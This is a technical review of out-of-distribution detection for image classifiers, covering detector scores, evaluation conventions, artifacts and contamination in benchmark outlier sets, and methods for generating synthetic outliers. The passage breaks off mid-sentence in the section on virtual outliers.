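# Generated versus natural outliers in out-of-distribution detection

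## What OOD detection measures and what a stand-in must reproduce

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. An OOD detector gives each input a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the classifier's answer or hands the case to a person. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) includes the examples of a food classifier to which a user uploads a selfie, and a driving system that should return control to the driver when it meets an object absent from its training data.

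To build and test such detectors, researchers need outliers, which are inputs a detector should flag. They can collect natural outliers, such as photographs of other things. They can also generate outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones; a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step; a language model; or the classifier itself. Generated outliers are easy to make in quantity, but they carry artifacts, which are regularities that come from how an image or text was made rather than from its content. Whether they can replace natural outliers depends on what a replacement must get right, which can mean several things.

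### Known classes, novel classes and two kinds of shift

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier is trained on 50,000 of them and tested on the other 10,000. These ten classes are its known classes, and new photographs from the same source are in-distribution (ID) data. An apple or a mountain belongs to a novel class. The classifier has no output for "apple", so it divides its probability among the ten known classes and often assigns nearly all of it to one.

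A picture of an apple differs from the training data in what it shows, which is a semantic shift, while a blurred photograph of a dog differs only in how it looks, which is a covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the usual formal definition of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, $P_{train}(X) \neq P_{test}(X)$, but the relation between input and label, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. For example, a vision system may encounter a new category, such as a bicycle, in ordinary daylight, or familiar categories in unfamiliar light at night.

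Most research on OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift. Yang and colleagues argue that people usually want a classifier to keep working when the lighting or style changes, and that only a new class leaves it with no possible right answer. They allow exceptions, such as medical images, where a cautious system might reject anything unlike its training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that many later papers use, therefore counts the blurry dog as ID. It also includes a harder test that mixes such altered images into the ID data, and every current detector had serious trouble with it.

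That result matters for generated outliers because an image of an apple from a diffusion model usually shifts along both axes. Its class is new, and its pixels come from a generator instead of a camera. The detector returns a single score, so we can't tell from it how much is due to the new class and how much to the generator.

Researchers also sort outliers by how closely they resemble the ID data, calling similar data near-OOD and clearly different data far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' near group contains CIFAR-100, which has 100 other object classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs from which they removed 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR. Their far group contains handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still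 uses this split.

The basis for the split between near- and far-OOD sets varies by dataset. For CIFAR-10 it is image content, but for ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" there means hard to detect. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that the terms lack a model-independent measure of nearness. They propose two criteria, visual similarity and similarity of meaning. Near-OOD images look like the training data but differ in meaning, while far-OOD images differ in both. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) drops the sharp boundary and measures the degree of each shift.

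### Four detector scores

Most detectors reuse what the classifier already computes. The network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its features, and then into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, with $K = 10$ for CIFAR-10. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

In all the scores below, a higher value means that the input is more likely to be OOD. Many papers use the opposite sign.

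The oldest of them is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced as a baseline:

$$S_{MSP}(x) = -\max_c p_c(x)$$

If the classifier's highest class probability is 0.99, the score is −0.99. If it assigns equal probability to all ten classes, the score is −0.1, the highest possible.

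Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to use the logits before the softmax has rescaled them:

$$S_{energy}(x) = E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, which they recommend leaving at 1. At $T = 1$, $\log \max_c p_c(x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$. The softmax score therefore depends only on how far the top logit is above the others, while the energy also depends on the top logit's size. In one example from their paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had nearly identical softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

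Distance-based detectors look at the features instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and then measure the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

$$S_{Mah}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

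This assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption on their own networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that it failed. Their alternative scales every feature vector to length 1, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image, $S_{kNN}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.

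Lee and colleagues also applied their score to earlier layers of the network and often got better separation there than at the last layer, including for Tiny ImageNet. Early layers respond mostly to edges and texture. If generators leave traces in the texture, a detector that uses those layers may well be more sensitive to the traces than MSP is.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the two conventions

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) has a simple reading. Draw one outlier and one ID image at random, and ask how often the outlier gets the higher score:

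$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{out}) > S(x_{in})\big)$$

A detector that guesses reaches 50% and a perfect one 100%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a working system has to pick one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, measures performance at a single strict threshold. Here it means the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

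Papers differ on which images count as positives when they report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) count outliers as positives, so they report the share of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Lee and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues count ID images as positives. Zhang and colleagues went back to outliers as positives in 2023, so a paper's date is not a reliable guide to its convention. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

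Two of these papers allow a direct check because both report MSP on a Wide Residual Network, a standard image classifier, with 5.16% test error on CIFAR-10.

| Outliers | AUROC, Hendrycks and colleagues | AUROC, Liu and colleagues | FPR95, Hendrycks and colleagues | FPR95, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.8 | 91.89 | 28.8 | 48.49 |
| Textures | 88.4 | 88.50 | 42.8 | 59.28 |
| Places365 | 87.8 | 88.20 | 47.5 | 59.48 |

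The AUROC values agree to within half a point, but the FPR95 values differ by 12 to 20 points. The detector is very likely the same, and the gap comes from the convention. Reading the two FPR95 columns as a comparison of methods would wrongly suggest a large deterioration.

The choice of positive class matters even more for generated outliers, because a generator sometimes produces an image of a known class by mistake. Suppose that one "outlier" in ten is a picture of a cat or a truck, indistinguishable from ID data, and that the detector separates the other nine perfectly. With ID images as positives, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of the faulty images, so FPR95 is 9.5%. With outliers as positives, the detector must flag half of the faulty images to reach 95%, so it also flags half of the ID images, and FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is 95% in both cases.

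### The outlier exposure loss

A classifier can also learn from outliers directly. In outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, the network keeps learning its normal task and at the same time learns to be uncertain on a set of outliers. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{out}}\big[H(U; p(x'))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on ID images, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $U$ and the network's output on an outlier:

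$$H(U; p(x')) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p_c(x')$$

For ten classes, the lowest value of the outlier term is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, which the network reaches by giving each class a probability of 0.1. An output of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the rest gives a loss of about 4.15. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and at these values the method hardly affected classification accuracy.

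Because the second term does not refer to novel classes, any feature that separates the training outliers from the ID data will lower the loss, whether it is the shape of an apple or a trace of image compression. A feature that works for one outlier set but fails for outliers in general is a shortcut. Hendrycks and colleagues already ran into this problem with natural text. When they did not first make the outliers more similar to the ID data, the network could learn easy cues, and the detectors were weaker.

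Even a detector that needs no extra training has settings to choose, such as $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score. Zhang and colleagues reserve 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for this, from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. They also keep the classes of training outliers separate from those of test outliers. An earlier version of their benchmark let the two overlap, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

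### Three meanings of "good proxy"

Generated outliers can thus replace natural ones in testing, training or tuning. A claim that they are "realistic enough" may refer to any of the following properties.

- *Score agreement*: a detector gives generated outliers the same distribution of scores as natural ones, so its AUROC and FPR95 come out the same.
- *Rank agreement*: several detectors stand in the same order on generated as on natural outliers, whatever the values.
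- *Training transfer*: a detector trained or tuned on generated outliers works as well on natural outliers as one trained or tuned on natural outliers.

If every detector scored exactly the same on the stand-in as on the natural outliers, the detectors would also rank in the same order. In practice the scores match only approximately, so the ranking can differ. The AUROC values in this table are invented.

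| Detector | Natural outliers | Generated set P | Generated set Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88 | 78 | 90 |
| Energy | 89 | 79 | 89 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90 | 80 | 88 |

Suppose two detectors have similar AUROC on natural outliers. If stand-in set P lowers both scores by ten points, it still ranks the detectors correctly. Set Q can reverse their order even if it changes each score by no more than two points. Gaps this small are common. On CIFAR-10, for example, Liu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.90 for MSP and 91.88 for energy across six natural outlier sets.

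Training transfer can fail even when the scores match exactly. For example, a generator might leave a faint grid in every image that does not affect the outputs of an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Every detector built on that classifier then scores generated apples like photographed ones. But if the same images are used for outlier exposure, the grid is in every outlier and in no ID image, so the network can satisfy the second term of the loss by making an uncertain prediction whenever the grid is present. Photographed apples have no grid, so the detector may be no better at flagging them than before.

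Rank agreement without score agreement also occurs in real data. Mukhoti and colleagues used a GAN to generate near-OOD images for ImageNet and compared them with ImageNet-O, a set of natural images from outside the ImageNet classes. Four vision transformers (a type of image classifier) scored 85 to 91% AUROC on the natural set and 77 to 85% on the generated one. Each model scored about 7 to 9 points lower on the generated set, but their order was the same. The evidence is thin because the four models belong to one family and were all scored in the same way, so we can infer little from it about whether generated images would rank MSP, energy and a distance score correctly.

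Their CIFAR-100 experiment suggests that generated outliers can be useful in training even when detection scores on them differ from those on natural outliers. A Wide Residual Network reached 62.69% AUROC on the generated outliers and 81.84% on Tiny ImageNet, yet outlier exposure on the generated images raised the Tiny ImageNet figure to 85.63%. This is an improvement over training without outliers, but showing full training transfer would require a comparison with training on a large and varied natural set.

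All three properties also depend on the choice of natural outliers. Sun and colleagues compared six detectors on CIFAR-10 without contrastive learning (a training method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space). Of these, the Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC on SVHN, 97.80%, and the worst on Places365, 69.56%, though both are natural sets. A single generated set could not reproduce both rankings, so a claim of rank agreement means little unless the natural set is specified.

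## Choosing natural outliers to compare against

A reliable comparison between generated and natural outliers depends on the quality of the natural set. If the natural images also contain artifacts, or if some of them show known classes, a generated set could match their detection scores because of these flaws. Tiny ImageNet is the usual natural set for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and researchers have found both problems in it.

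### Tiny ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels

Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives its size as 100,000 images, and its test set has another 10,000. The same paper found CIFAR-10 in 87% of the OOD publications it reviewed, so most detectors have to work on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Tiny ImageNet images are larger and have to be reduced to that size.

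Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, did this in two ways. For the "crop" version they cut a random 32-by-32 patch out of each test image, and for the "resize" version they shrank the whole image. They made the same two versions of LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene. The paper introduced the detector ODIN, which divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly alters each image to raise its top softmax probability before it reads off that probability. With a DenseNet classifier, and with ID images as positives, the FPR95 values were:

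| Classifier trained on | Tiny ImageNet version | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | crop | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | resize | 40.8 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | crop | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | resize | 82.2 | 44.3 |

The cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet come from the same 10,000 photographs, yet with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, ODIN accepts 27 percentage points more of the resized images than of the crops as in-distribution. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because a crop contains only local detail, while a resized image keeps the overall layout and so looks more like a CIFAR picture. The cropped sets also tended to be further from CIFAR-100 by maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between image sets, which supports this explanation. A paper that reports a result "on Tiny ImageNet" without giving the version therefore omits a detail that can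 affect the result more than the choice of detector.

### Noise in the resized images

The resized files became a popular benchmark. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, looked at the pictures themselves and found artificial noise in both the LSUN and the Tiny ImageNet files, which they blame on broken image operations. To measure how much this noise gives away, they wrote a detector that involves no neural network. It starts from the total variation of an image, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

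$$TV(x) = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{N}} \lVert x^{(i)} - x^{(j)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. A uniformly grey image has a total variation of 0. A one-channel checkerboard of 32 by 32 pixels with values 0 and 1 has 1,984, because it has 1,984 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours and each pair differs by 1. The smoothness score is the distance from the average over the $M$ training images:

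$$S_{smooth}(x) = \Big| TV(x) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} TV(x_m) \Big|$$

This score cannot distinguish an apple from a truck. The table compares its AUROC, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, to those of three detectors from the same paper. "Rotation" is a network trained without class labels to recognise how an image has been rotated and shifted. CSI, the paper's own method, also needs no labels and learns to separate images from rotated copies of themselves. MSP uses an ordinary classifier.

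| Outliers | Smoothness | MSP | Rotation | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 95.70 | 90.7 | 92.8 | 97.5 |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.13 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 90.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 90.53 | 88.3 | 94.2 | 97.6 |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.76 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 89.2 |
| SVHN | 85.88 | 88.6 | 97.8 | 99.8 |

On both resized sets, the smoothness score beats MSP on a trained classifier. On the "FIX" sets, which Tack and colleagues made as replacements using a standard resizing function, the score performs close to chance or below it.

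The noise also changes the ranking of detectors. On the old files, the rotation detector beats MSP by 2 points on LSUN and 6 on Tiny ImageNet, but on the replacements MSP is ahead on both. The rotation detector's score falls a lot and MSP's only a little, so the rotation detector probably relies on the noise more. A generated set that ranked these two detectors in the same order as the old natural set would rank them in the opposite order to the new one.

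Faulty resizing is probably not the only reason for the lower scores, because the FIX sets also contain different photographs. Tack and colleagues drew 1,000 new images from each of ten LSUN training classes, and 10,000 from a 30-class subset of ImageNet that excludes the four classes overlapping with CIFAR-10 (airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner). Some later work still uses the old files. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) reports both versions of LSUN side by side, so readers can see the difference.

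A high smoothness score, such as the one in the SVHN row, does not necessarily come from a processing fault. Tack and colleagues report no resizing error in SVHN, and its close-up photographs of house numbers may vary less from pixel to pixel than photographs of animals and vehicles do. The score shows that two sets differ in low-level statistics, but someone still has to look at the images to find out why.

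### The same photographs under four interpolation methods

Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) ran a cleaner experiment in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, changing only the resizing method. They used the image library Pillow to shrink 10,000 LSUN test images in four ways. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one source pixel for each output pixel and ignores those in between, so fine patterns turn into jagged edges and speckle, an effect called aliasing. Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos interpolation compute each output pixel as a weighted average of several source pixels, which suppresses most of the aliasing.

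They tested four detectors on a ResNet-34 classifier: MSP, energy, the Gram-matrix detector and their own method, AMP. The Gram-matrix detector checks whether correlations between features inside the network stay within the range found in training. AMP presents each image as its difference from several randomly chosen training images and uses the disagreement among the resulting predictions. The values are FPR95 with ID images as positives.

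| ID data | Detector | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 69.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 38.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
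| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the Gram-matrix detector misses 1.8% of the outliers under nearest-neighbour interpolation, the best result of the four detectors, but 49.0% under bicubic interpolation, the worst. The photographs and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the detector's apparent success was almost entirely a response to aliasing. MSP changes by only 4 to 6 points. This fits the idea that detectors that use the network's internal features respond more to texture, although energy uses only the output and still loses about 30 points on CIFAR-100.

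The three smoother methods usually give results within 4 points of each other. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict this in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, where they found that linear interpolation left severe aliasing and switched to Lanczos. The findings probably differ because software libraries implement the same filter differently. Some average over a wider area when they shrink an image, and others blend only the few pixels around each sampling point. Anirudh and Thiagarajan cite earlier work that found Pillow's bicubic filter more reliable than the resizing in OpenCV, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Knowing the filter's name is therefore not enough to reproduce a test set.

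ODIN also lost some of its advantage with Lanczos resizing. Using a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that ODIN did worse than MSP on Tiny ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 74.41 versus 58.26. In the original paper, ODIN had beaten MSP on every dataset. The networks and settings differ, so resizing may be only part of the reason.

### Known classes among the outliers

Even with perfect resizing, an outlier set can contain images that are not outliers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021) looked for CIFAR-10 classes in Tiny ImageNet. They first picked out whole classes, including six breeds of dog and three kinds of cat, then searched the remaining images for CIFAR-10 objects under other labels, such as a dog sitting in a bucket. Of 10,000 images, 1,207 belonged to a CIFAR-10 class and 2,502 to a CIFAR-100 class.

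By these counts, about 12% of the Tiny ImageNet test images show known classes, so a detector that goes by content and accepts 95% of ID images should accept more than 11% of the set. In earlier results that counted the whole set as OOD, however, ODIN had an FPR95 of 0.46%. It must have rejected nearly all of the ImageNet dogs and cats along with everything else, so it was separating two image collections rather than known classes from novel ones. After Yang and colleagues moved the known-class images to the ID side and replaced nearest-neighbour with bilinear resizing, ODIN's FPR95 rose to 55.0%, and the energy score's rose from 1.56% to 50.6%. Both changes contributed to the rise, so these figures do not give the effect of contamination alone.

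Current benchmarks delete the overlapping images instead of moving them. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), removed the same 1,207 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues report only the 1,203 images already mentioned, with no separate count for CIFAR-100, as does *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Anyone who uses CIFAR-100 as ID data should check which list the code applies, because its overlap is about twice that of CIFAR-10.

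Searching by label is quicker but misses cases. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* criticises earlier work for matching classes only by exact name. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) improves on this by using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. It drops any Tiny ImageNet class that is identical to a CIFAR-100 class or lies below one in the tree, which removes 42 of the 200 classes (21%). Yang and colleagues found 25% of images by checking classes and inspecting the images themselves.

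For ImageNet classifiers the problem is much worse, because a thousand known classes cover a good part of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and counted an image as ID if a known object appeared anywhere in it, even in the background. The table gives the percentage of ID images they found in seven sets and the resulting limits on AUROC and FPR95, calculated as earlier for faulty outliers. If a share $c$ of a set is ID, the highest AUROC is $1 - c/2$ and the lowest FPR95, with ID images as positives, is $0.95c$.

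| Outlier set for ImageNet | Images with known classes | Highest AUROC | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 70% | 57% |
| Species (plants, animals, fungi) | 57.0% | 72% | 54% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet classes) | 41.6% | 79% | 40% |
| Textures (surface patterns) | 25.6% | 87% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 90% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 99% | 2% |

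With 400 images per set, the larger percentages are uncertain by about 5 points either way. Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two causes of contamination. Categorical contamination occurs when a whole class overlaps with a known one, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Incidental contamination occurs when individual images contain known objects, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures or a plate next to a table knife. Removing overlapping classes addresses only categorical contamination. After other researchers removed four overlapping classes from Textures, about 20% of the remaining images still contained known objects.

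Contamination penalises the better detector more. In one of the paper's examples, a vision transformer correctly classifies a pole beside an empty desert road with high confidence, which counts as a false positive because the image is labelled an outlier. An older ResNet-50 misses the pole and has low confidence, so it is counted as having detected an outlier. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. The uncleaned set had understated the difference between the two scores.

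Mukhoti and colleagues found that classifiers scored lower on generated images than on ImageNet-O, but about a fifth of ImageNet-O shows known classes. Removing those images would probably raise the natural scores and widen the gap, unless the generated images have a similar fault. Zhang and colleagues assign SSB-hard to the near-OOD group because detectors do badly on it, but two in five of its images contain known objects, which will make the set look difficult regardless of what the other images show. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* still uses SSB-hard.

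Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and difficult set of outliers requires checking every image by hand. WordNet does not help enough because its tree has gaps. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet its pictures mostly show German shepherds. An automatic filter would need the very detector that the set is meant to test. Their set, NINCO, has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes and comes with a separate group of synthetic test images. The three researchers checked every photograph alongside a classifier's five best guesses and left out any doubtful case.

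### Preparing a reference set

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to measure generated outliers against natural ones.

1. Shrink ID and outlier images from their full-size originals with the same library, version and filter. This is easy when both come from ImageNet. CIFAR images are available only at 32 by 32 pixels, so there the best option is a filter that suppresses aliasing, such as Pillow's bicubic, applied to the outliers. CIFAR-100 is a useful second reference for CIFAR-10, because its images come from the same source and need no resizing at all.

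2. Store both sides in the same file format. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave faint edges between them. CIFAR comes as uncompressed pixel values and Tiny ImageNet as JPEG files. None of the experiments above varied the format, so the size of its effect on these sets is unknown, but saving every image without loss after resizing costs almost nothing. Saving a small JPEG again in a lossless format does not remove the marks it already has.

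3. Remove overlapping classes with WordNet, then look through the remaining images. For a large set, a random sample of 400 gives a usable estimate of what is left, and the formulas above convert it into a limit on the scores. Keep the known-class images that come out, because they are a useful control.

4. Use several sets at different distances. For CIFAR-10 these could be CIFAR-100 and the cleaned Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD data, and SVHN and Textures as far-OOD data. For ImageNet, NINCO, OpenImage-O and the iNaturalist plants have the fewest known objects. Leave out any set that the network saw in pre-training. Cohen and colleagues dropped ImageNet as an outlier set for this reason.

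5. Run the smoothness score on every set. An AUROC far from 50% in either direction calls for a look at the images. It can fall well below 50% because the score measures distance from the average, so a set of unusually uniform images will appear more typical than the ID data. A value near 50% rules out only this one difference, and generators may leave traces that total variation does not register.

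6. Score the known-class images from step 3 against the ID test images with the detectors under study. If dogs and cats from Tiny ImageNet reach an AUROC of 70% against CIFAR-10, the detector is responding to the source of the pictures, or to unusual views of familiar animals, and some of its success on the novel classes probably has the same cause.

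## Ways to generate outliers from a model

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 mostly makes more airplanes, cats and trucks, because its training rewards images that resemble the training data. To generate outliers, researchers need to push images away from the known classes while keeping them looking like photographs. The methods differ mainly in what they use to do each.

### GANs that aim for the edge of the training data

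In an ordinary GAN, the generator $G$ competes with a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The four researchers who proposed the Mahalanobis score added a classifier to this contest in another paper, *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2018). Their joint objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{in}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim G}\big[KL(U \,\|\, p(x'))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{in}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim G}\big[\log(1 - D(x'))\big]$$

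Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last two are the usual GAN loss. The second term measures how far the classifier's output on a generated image is from uniform. It equals the outlier exposure term $H(U; p(x'))$ minus the constant $\log K$.

The classifier and the generator are both trained to lower the second term. The classifier does so by making less confident predictions on generated images, and the generator by producing images on which those predictions already have low confidence. A clear picture of a truck would raise this term, while $D$ would classify random noise as generated. The generator therefore produces images at the low-density edge of the training data, and a larger $\beta$ moves them further out.

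However, a classifier's uncertainty about an image is only weak evidence that the image is novel. The classifier may also be unsure about a badly lit cat, or about a shape halfway between a cat and a dog. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021), in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, object that samples from the border of the ID data may not be OOD at all. The generated outliers may also lack variety, because GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator keeps making a few kinds of image that score well with the other networks.

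Mukhoti and colleagues replaced the single classifier with an ensemble of $M$ networks, since one network can be confidently wrong about a new class. They measure novelty by the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MI}(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}(x)\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 0 for a fully certain prediction and highest for a uniform one. Suppose there are two networks and two classes. If one network assigns probability 1 to "cat" and the other assigns probability 1 to "dog", their average prediction is 50:50, with entropy $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while each network's own prediction has entropy 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. If both networks predict 50:50, the two terms cancel and the mutual information is 0. The loss therefore favors images on which the networks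 disagree over images on which they are all equally uncertain.

For realism they use LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgement. It compares the features $\phi^l$ that a pre-trained network computes for two images at several layers $l$, where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the feature map:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \big\lVert \phi^l(x) - \phi^l(x') \big\rVert_2^2$$

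To make near-OOD images, the generator minimises its ordinary loss plus a weighted LPIPS distance to training images, minus a weighted mutual information:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big] + \lambda_p\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{LPIPS}(x, G(z))\big] - \lambda_s\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{MI}(G(z))\big]$$

Reversing the signs of the two added terms instead produces an image that looks different but keeps its class. To create this kind of change, called covariate shift, Mukhoti and colleagues use Pix-2-Pix, a GAN that transforms an existing image rather than starting from noise.

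The ensemble can disagree for reasons other than a new class. A two-headed animal may cause as much disagreement as an apple would. The objective doesn't require a coherent object, so some of the images may belong to no real class, unlike those in Tiny ImageNet. The generator also trains directly against the ensemble's gradients, so it may find patterns that make these particular networks disagree without changing what a person sees.

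### Samples from the classifier itself

A classifier can also serve as a generator without any further training. Zhao and colleagues call their method FIG, for fine-tuning discriminators by implicit generators ("discriminator" here means the classifier). They look for images that the classifier labels with high confidence although they resemble nothing in the training set. High confidence means low entropy, so they define a distribution that favours low-entropy images and approximate it with an energy function:

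$$E_{FIG}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} f_c(x)\,\big(1 - e^{f_c(x)}\big)$$

$E_{FIG}$ differs from the energy score $S_{energy}$, though both use the same logits. The sampler starts from uniform noise with pixel values between −1 and 1. At each step it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers $E_{FIG}$, adds a little random noise, and clips the result to the allowed range. This procedure, Langevin dynamics, usually takes 10 to 100 steps and stops when the classifier's confidence levels off. Zhao and colleagues then train the classifier to be less confident on the samples, draw new ones from the updated classifier, and repeat.

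Low energy does not guarantee low entropy. With two classes, logits of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −737 and a nearly certain prediction. Logits of 5 and 5 give a lower energy, about −1,474, but an evenly split prediction. Lowering this energy therefore does not always produce the confidently classified images that the method needs.

Zhao and colleagues assume that most samples the classifier labels with high confidence fall outside the known classes, because those classes fill only a small part of the space of possible images. The method does not enforce realism, and they note that the samples need not correspond to real objects and that generating anything visually meaningful takes many more steps. The samples are also specific to one classifier, and those drawn from one network architecture did not repair a classifier with a different one.

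FIG samples are a poor replacement for natural outliers in a test. The sampler searches for images with a high top probability, so MSP will rate them as ID by construction. Their low scores are weak evidence of how MSP would score a photograph of an apple.

### Virtual outliers in feature space

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), generates no images at all. It fits a normal distribution to the feature vectors of each known class, with one shared covariance matrix as in the Mahalanobis score. It then draws candidate vectors $v$ from that distribution and keeps only the unlikely ones:

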